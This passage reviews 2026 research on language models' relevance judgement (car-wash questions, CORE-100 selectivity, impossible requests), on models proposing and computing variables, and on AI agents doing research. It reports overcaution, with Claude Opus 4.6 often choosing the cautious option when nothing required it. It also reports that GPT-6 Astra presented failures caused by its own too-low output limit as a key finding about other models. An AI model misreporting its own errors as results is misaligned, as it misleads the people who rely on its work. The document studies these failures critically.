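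The improvement did not hold in a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) found that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 100 times out of 100 with the framework alone. When the same framework was placed inside the much longer instructions of Jo's interview-coaching program, the model gave no correct answers out of 20 with one user profile and six with another. Those instructions told the model to lead with specifics. In one run it began with "Short answer: Walk." and then worked through the four steps, correctly noting that the car had to be there. Neither study included an errand for which walking was the right answer, so they can't show whether the framework makes a model think about the car or just makes it recommend driving more often.

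### Changing the distance

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed experiments that could distinguish these. The first version of their study, from March 2026, reported that the distance had between 8.7 and 38 times as much influence on the answer as the purpose of the trip. The revised version treats such ratios only as a rough ranking, because they depend heavily on how one rewords the question, and relies instead on comparisons between matched questions.

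One set of comparisons used seven models with downloadable weights, whose probabilities for each answer researchers can measure directly. The score was

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

It is positive when the model prefers walking, and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for three errands that require a car: washing it, refuelling it and replacing a flat tyre. For comparison, they did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where the distance really should decide. A model that took the condition fully into account would have a negative score at every distance for the three car errands. Here are three of the models:

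| | Score at 10 m, car wash | Score at 10 m, coffee | Prefers driving to car wash from | Prefers driving to coffee from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.8 | 26.7 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.9 | 8.4 | 2 km | 5 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | 0.9 | 10 m | 500 m |

Li and colleagues concluded that distance sets the decision and the purpose of the trip only shifts it. For Qwen3-32B, the purpose cuts the odds in favour of walking 10 metres from about 4,400 to 1 to 134 to 1, but the preference for walking then fades with distance in much the same way as it does for coffee. This pattern held for all seven models and all three errands, with correlations of at least 0.80 between the two curves.

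GPT-OSS-120B preferred to drive to the car wash at 100 metres in all six wordings of the question, but this right answer can mislead, because its curve had the same shape as the other models' curves and only started lower. For the tyre shop, its curve started slightly higher, and the model preferred to walk at 10 metres. In Opper's test, where the same model wrote out its reasoning, it was right in only one of ten attempts. A sloping curve is not itself a mistake, since a model could be correct at every distance and just more confident at some, but the model is wrong at distances where the score rises above zero.

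### Selectivity

A model that always recommends driving would get the car wash question right without considering the car. To detect this, Li and colleagues give each model two versions of a question. In the active version, an unstated condition rules out the easy option. In the removed version, a small edit makes the condition irrelevant. In an invented example, someone asks whether to walk or take the van to collect a sofa from a shop across the street, and the edit changes the sofa to a cushion. Selectivity is

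S = p_A − p_R

where p_A is how often the model chooses the careful option (the van) in the active version, and p_R is how often it chooses it in the removed version. A model that always picks the van has S = 1 − 1 = 0, and so does one that always walks. A model that takes the van for the sofa and walks for the cushion has S = 1.

CORE-100 is a set of 100 such pairs. The two versions in each pair differ in length by at most two words, and two people checked that only the intended fact had changed. At least four of five raters had to agree on the best choice in each version, and the edit had to reverse that choice. In July 2026, ten models answered each question seven times.

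| | Careful option, condition applies | Careful option, condition absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 12.1% | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 19.2% | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 22.6% | 0.714 |
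| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 24.9% | 0.652 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 23.7% | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.410 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the condition applied. On an ordinary test, which asks only such questions, it would have come first with a perfect score. But it also chose the careful option in 18.4% of the cases where nothing required it, and in 19 of the 100 pairs it usually gave the careful answer to both versions. These errors were rarely random, because it gave almost every question the same answer all seven times. Its perfect score therefore came partly from a general leaning toward the careful option, which is always correct when the condition applies. The study measured only answers, so the cause of this leaning is unknown. It may be sensible in some situations, since taking a van to collect a cushion wastes only a little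 petrol, while walking to collect a sofa fails altogether. However, the raters faced the same choice and made this mistake about half as often.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher than the raters because it almost never missed a condition. That gained it 2.8 percentage points over them, but it lost 1.9 by being overcautious a little more often, which left it 0.9 points ahead. A lead this small does not show that the model is better than people at this task, but the result is still impressive because the comparison favours the raters. Li and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least four in five raters agreed, so the raters' selectivity could not have fallen below 0.6. The same ratings also supplied the human score, so new raters might do worse.

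The models had the most trouble with conditions that require something to be present at the destination, as in the car wash question. On average, the ten models respected these conditions 73% of the time, compared with 92% or more for every other type. GPT-5.4 was right in every active case of the other four types, but only 47% of the time when something had to be present. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no such mistakes. When the question stated the condition, Llama 4 Scout's overall accuracy in active cases rose from about 80% to 97%, so it could usually apply a condition that it had missed when the condition was unstated.

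### Prompts and graders that reward caution

Jo's remedy also looks weaker when both versions are scored. Li and colleagues tried three instructions on four models: to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal requires, and to break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and instruction reliably improved selectivity, and only by 0.041. Listing the conditions made GPT-5.4 more cautious where the condition was absent and barely changed its answers where it applied. A further instruction was to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. It raised the share of condition-absent cases in which DeepSeek R1 chose the careful option from 12% to about 43%, which lowered the model's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53.

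Some of the earlier gains had come only from questions without the condition. On an older and looser set of 500 questions, listing the conditions raised the share that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly in all ten attempts from 51.2% to 57.8%. On the questions where the condition applied, however, that share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

Graders can make the same mistake. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade a sample of answers after telling it which condition each pair was about. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers to removed versions as wrong. Without that information, it graded all of them correctly.

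### Impossible requests

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out as written, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon, lighting a lighter 50 metres underwater, or preventing yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today. Each request contains numbers that invite a calculation. A model passes if it points out the problem and does not then give a plan.

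Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 54.8% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed only 14.4%, although it had come first on CORE-100. The contrast arises partly because Wu and colleagues rewrote candidate requests until a strong model failed them, and kept those. They say the set is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often they occur in everyday use. The task also differs, since a CORE-100 question offers a workable option, whereas here the model has to reject the user's request. GLM-5.1 identified the problem but completed the task anyway in 44% of cases, which looks more like excessive compliance than a failure to find the relevant fact. When Wu and colleagues asked about the same facts without the misleading task, the models usually answered correctly.

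Every request contains a hidden problem, so a model could do well by objecting to all of them. The results would be easier to interpret if each request were paired with a similar one that was possible.

### Have language models solved the relevance problem?

One view is that language models have solved the frame problem for practical purposes. Oka leans toward this view, and some people who doubted the technology have changed their minds. The writer Sarah Constantin, for example, no longer holds her 2023 doubts that existing kinds of AI were close to acting competently in the world. CORE-100 provides the best support for this view. Its questions cover many kinds of errand, state none of the conditions, and would have been far beyond the programs that Dreyfus criticised. Several models answer them about as well as people do, without anyone having listed which facts are relevant to which. But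 each question has two options and depends on one condition that nearly everybody knows. Fodor's scientist has to see that a falling apple bears on the moon's orbit without being given options or being able to rely on common knowledge.

Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks do well on cases close to their training data and poorly on others. On this view, language models have trained on so much text that they seldom meet a truly new case, which hides the relevance problem without solving it. Mirzadeh's conclusion about pattern matching is similar. The car wash question fits this account well. Many texts recommend walking short distances, but people rarely write that a car must be at the car wash, because it is too obvious to mention. Since February 2026 they have written it many times. In a later vote that Opper organised, one answer cited the published test and the models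 that had passed it, so a correct answer to that question is no longer good evidence that a model can judge relevance. Memory of that question cannot explain the results on CORE-100, though, because its pairs were new and small edits reversed the right answers. Marcus's general claim is harder to test, because outsiders usually can't check what a model trained on. It also applies to people to some extent, since someone who had never heard of a car wash could not answer the question either.

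Li and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, think that prominent details in a question still have too much influence. The distance curves are strong evidence of this for the seven small and medium-sized models tested, but nobody has published such curves for the leading commercial models in the study. For these, the best evidence is their uneven success. GPT-5.4 was perfect on four types of condition but wrong half the time on a fifth that is no harder for people. A general ability to find what matters would not obviously produce that pattern, which is more like a large collection of learned associations with gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had no such gap in CORE-100, but they did not reliably set a condition aside when it did not apply.

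These figures are for models from the first half of 2026, and newer versions have tended to do better. On Wu's impossible requests, Claude Opus improved from 44.5% to 54.8% between versions 4.6 and 4.7, and GPT from 41.2% to 45.5% between 5.4 and 5.5. A later model may well close the remaining gap with people on CORE-100, which tests conditions that people already know and can agree about.

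## Language models that propose variables, 2022 to 2026

Language models have learned a great deal from text about which variables affect an outcome. For example, a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, so its location matters. This knowledge can be useful before anyone has collected data. In the pneumonia project, clinical experts chose the inputs, which did not include treatment. A designer can now describe a task to a language model and ask which variables to record. Since 2022, researchers have tested how well language models select columns by name, compute new columns from existing ones, and name variables that a study left out.

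### Selecting columns by name

*LMPriors* (2022) uses a prompt that describes a medical institute that wants to predict breast cancer. The prompt includes a few worked examples, which mark "lump size" Y for important and "patient name" N for not important, each with a reason. The model then fills in the answer for a new variable. The examples also pass on their author's assumptions. "Birthplace of patient" gets an N because a birthplace "cannot cause someone to get breast cancer", but it could still help predict the disease, which is more common in some countries than in others.

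In *LLM-Select*, Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024) gave language models only a dataset's column names and a description of the task. In one version, the model scored how important a column such as "blood pressure" would be for predicting heart failure. The columns that GPT-4 and similar models selected worked about as well as those selected by the lasso, which needs the data itself.

A later comparison, *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?* (Memar, Wang and Agah, 2026), was less favourable. Two language models selected columns based on the column names and summaries such as each column's average, without seeing any rows. A program that combines decision trees then used the selected columns to predict a category in three of the six test tables and a number in the other three.

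| | Columns kept | AUC, categories | R², numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All columns | 100% | 0.909 | 0.701 |
| Lasso | 67% | 0.910 | 0.620 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61% | 0.878 | 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 0.819 | 0.571 |

Keeping every column worked about as well as any selection, probably because tree methods handle irrelevant columns well. Qwen kept the fewest columns, but that doesn't fully explain its low scores, since statistical methods limited to a third of the columns still generally scored higher. Both language models date from 2024 and are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence of how those would perform.

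Memar and colleagues also tested whether Qwen was using the meaning of the column names. They had it select the same number of columns when given the real names, codes in place of the names, or the names shuffled among the columns. On the tables with numerical answers, R² was 0.20 higher with the real names than with codes, and 0.16 higher than with shuffled names. On the other tables, the difference in AUC was less than 0.02.

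Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, made a similar comparison with five newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Their models predicted numbers directly instead of selecting columns, but names can help with either task only if the model knows how the variables are related. Each model received a few labelled rows from one of 20 scientific datasets and predicted the answer for new rows. With five labelled rows, the names had these effects:

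| Names in the prompt | Change in R² compared with no names |
|---|---|
| Correct names | +0.343 |
| Correct names, but values on a different scale | +0.234 |
| Names shuffled among the columns | +0.046 |
| Names from an unrelated field | −0.063 |

Knowledge from text was most useful when there was a small amount of data. With 100 rows, the correct names added only 0.04. With no rows, the median R² was −0.335, which is worse than always guessing the average.

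With five rows of data, the language models had smaller percentage errors than the best conventional methods on all 20 datasets. Memory of the datasets can't explain this, because the result also held for the six that came out after all five models had finished training.

Ma and colleagues also built tasks in which only the names showed what each input did. Suppose the distance and time are equal in every example, so the speed is always 1. A model that uses the names will answer 2 for a distance of 10 and a time of 5, and swapping the names should change its answer to 0.5. In these tasks, swapping the names did reverse the relation the models predicted. As the models received more examples that contradicted the names, their predictions moved towards the examples. For four of the five models, this shift was consistent with Bayesian updating from a prior based on the names.

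### Computing new columns

A language model can also write code to compute a column that the table doesn't have. Suppose a table records the water and cement in each batch of concrete, and the task is to predict strength. Concrete is weaker when it has more water relative to cement, so a model trained on text about concrete might propose dividing the water column by the cement column. A batch with 150 kg of water and 300 kg of cement then gets the same value, 0.5, as a batch with 200 kg of water and 400 kg of cement.

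In CAAFE, a method that Hollmann, Müller and Hutter (2023) introduced in *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science*, a language model reads a description of a table and writes code for a new column. The program runs the code and keeps the column only if predictions on held-back data improve, then repeats the process. CAAFE improved results on 11 of 14 datasets and raised the average AUC from 0.798 to 0.822.

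In *TabDAG*, Volkova, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) replaced the single loop with an evolutionary search. Gemini 3 Flash proposes a change to a small program that computes new columns, and the search tests the result and keeps a varied collection of good programs to change further. Volkova and colleagues tested 100 candidates for each combination of ten datasets and three prediction methods. The new columns improved predictions in 26 of the 30 combinations, but the typical gain was about two thirds of the smallest difference the researchers counted as meaningful. With one tree-based method, R² for concrete strength rose from 0.930 to 0.940.

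Much of the gain came from what the language model had already learned. When Volkova and colleagues prompted it for columns without giving it any test results, the best of 16 proposals achieved a median of 79% of the search's gain. But a single proposal made predictions worse on half the datasets, so scores were still needed to pick out the good proposals.

The scores can mislead too. A model that predicts house prices might propose a column for the average price on the same street. If that average includes the house itself, and the street has only one house, the column contains the answer. It will score very well in testing but be useless for a house whose price is unknown. TabDAG checks for this by changing one row's answer and confirming that the row's new columns stay the same. Among the failures that Volkova and colleagues could inspect, this check had rejected 16 candidates from TabDAG,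 and 59 and 89 from two versions that rewrote the whole program each time.

The search still helped when Volkova and colleagues disguised or shuffled the column names, though it reached better results sooner with the correct names. Some of the gain therefore came from trying arithmetic operations and keeping those that worked, which requires no knowledge of concrete. They acknowledge that the model may have memorised some of the public datasets, and their tests don't rule this out.

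Every new column in these experiments is calculated from columns that had already been collected, and another program could reconstruct almost all of the new ones from the original table. This method could not have added the cupboard door to the cup-fetching model's variables.

### Naming what a study left out

Sheth, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2024), in *Hypothesizing Missing Causal Variables with LLMs*, tested whether a model can name a variable that is missing altogether. They took seven causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, and removed variables from them. A question about the pneumonia case might look like this:

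```
asthma  →  ?  →  risk of death
```

GPT-4 chose correctly every time on most of the graphs when the wrong options came from unrelated subjects. Sheth and colleagues suspected that models could choose correctly by recognising the subject, so they also tested them with a second missing variable from the same graph among the options, and with no options. The models were best at naming mediators, which lie on the path between a cause and its effect, and worse at naming causes and effects. Skill with mediators would be especially useful, because a missing step such as intensive care cannot be detected from the data.

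However, six of the seven graphs came from a well-known public collection. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, tested whether models such as GPT-4 had memorised graphs from this collection, including five of those six. They gave the models only a graph's name and asked for its variables, with a score of 1 meaning a complete list with no wrong entries. The score was 1 for Alarm, which has 37 variables, but only 0.06 for Insurance. Insurance was also the hardest graph for Sheth's models, as expected if they had relied on memory, though Sheth and colleagues suggested the reason was that it has the most arrows. Memorisation also varies between models. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that the small model gpt-5-nano reproduced a graph called Asia almost perfectly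 but showed little or no memory of four others, including Alarm.

Srivastava and colleagues then collected four graphs that experts published after the models' training ended. Given a graph's name and some of its variables, the models scored no more than 0.12 at naming the rest. When the prompt also included the arrows between the given variables, the scores ranged from 0 to 1. These scores are hard to interpret because a sensible suggestion counts as wrong if the experts did not include it.

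Sheth's seventh graph, which five experts had recently drawn up for Alzheimer's disease, has the same problem. Mixtral scored 0.77 on this graph when a language model judged its open-ended answers, above its average of 0.70. But it scored 0.31 on text similarity, below its average of 0.46. It is therefore still unclear whether models can name missing variables in unfamiliar graphs, and the answer depends heavily on how strict the comparison is.

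There is better evidence that models draw the arrows less accurately in new graphs. One method that uses only a language model scored 0.93 on the Asia graph and 0.54 on a new Alzheimer's graph. Combining the model's arrows with a statistical method raised the Alzheimer's score to 0.67, higher than either scored alone.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) makes new test graphs by randomly joining cause-and-effect pairs from web pages. A model can't have memorised such a graph as a whole, but its training data may well have included each pair. In all these tests, people have already written down the right answer, so a high score can't show that a model has discovered a new variable. A model could still remind a designer of a familiar variable they had overlooked.

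Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, asked for such reminders about four published medical studies. They gave four language models each study's supposed cause, outcome, measured confounders and results, and asked for three confounders that the study had not measured. They also asked how strong a confounder would have to be to explain the result, using a descendant of Cornfield's argument about smoking called the E-value:

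E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The risk ratio (RR) for smoking and a disease that scars the lungs was 2.13, which gives an E-value of 3.69. A hidden factor could explain the whole association if it was linked to smoking and to the disease by risk ratios of at least 3.69 each.

Xiang and colleagues judged the confounders suggested by all four models to be plausible. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini calculated all 11 E-values correctly. DeepSeek made small errors, and answered that hidden confounding could "possibly" explain the result in all 11 cases, which does not help a researcher decide which results to doubt. The prompt required three confounders whether or not three important ones existed, and Xiang and colleagues did not test the suggestions against data. Plausibility is a low standard, because a plausible confounder may make no difference to the result.

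Researchers sometimes can't adjust for all the confounders they have identified. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* reviewed causal graphs from published studies. For 19 of the 67 graphs meant to identify confounders, the analysis did not fully adjust for the confounders in the graph, in 15 cases because of missing data.

A language model can give a designer a longer list of candidate variables, including some the designer would not have thought of. Producing the list takes little effort, but measuring the variables on it can take a lot. A language model could suggest recording whether the cupboard door is open, but someone would still have to record it on every trip before training could show whether it matters.

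### Agents that run their own experiments

When an experiment runs on a computer, an AI agent can propose what to measure and then measure it. The research group Epoch AI has tested how well agents do this, as part of a trial of AI models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

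In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra was evaluating other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra reported this as a key finding about what the models could do. The variable that explained the failures was available to Astra, which had set it. Raising the limit and rerunning the test would have revealed the mistake.

Epoch repeated the trial in November with newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

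Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, gave agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and the research questions from two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts. Some of the directions the agents proposed impressed the reviewers, but the agents soon dropped these because of results from low-quality or synthetic data. Synthetic data are a poor basis for such a decision because they vary only in the ways someone programmed and can't reveal the influence of a variable that person overlooked. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. Still, the agents' logs support the criticism, and both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

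Over the same months, GPT-6 Astra helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two in theoretical physics. Solving such a problem can also require inventing a quantity that nobody had considered. But a mathematical problem comes with its terms defined, and the proof will fail if the new quantity is the wrong one. An experiment that measures the wrong thing still produces numbers, and some of those from Astra's pilot looked like a discovery.
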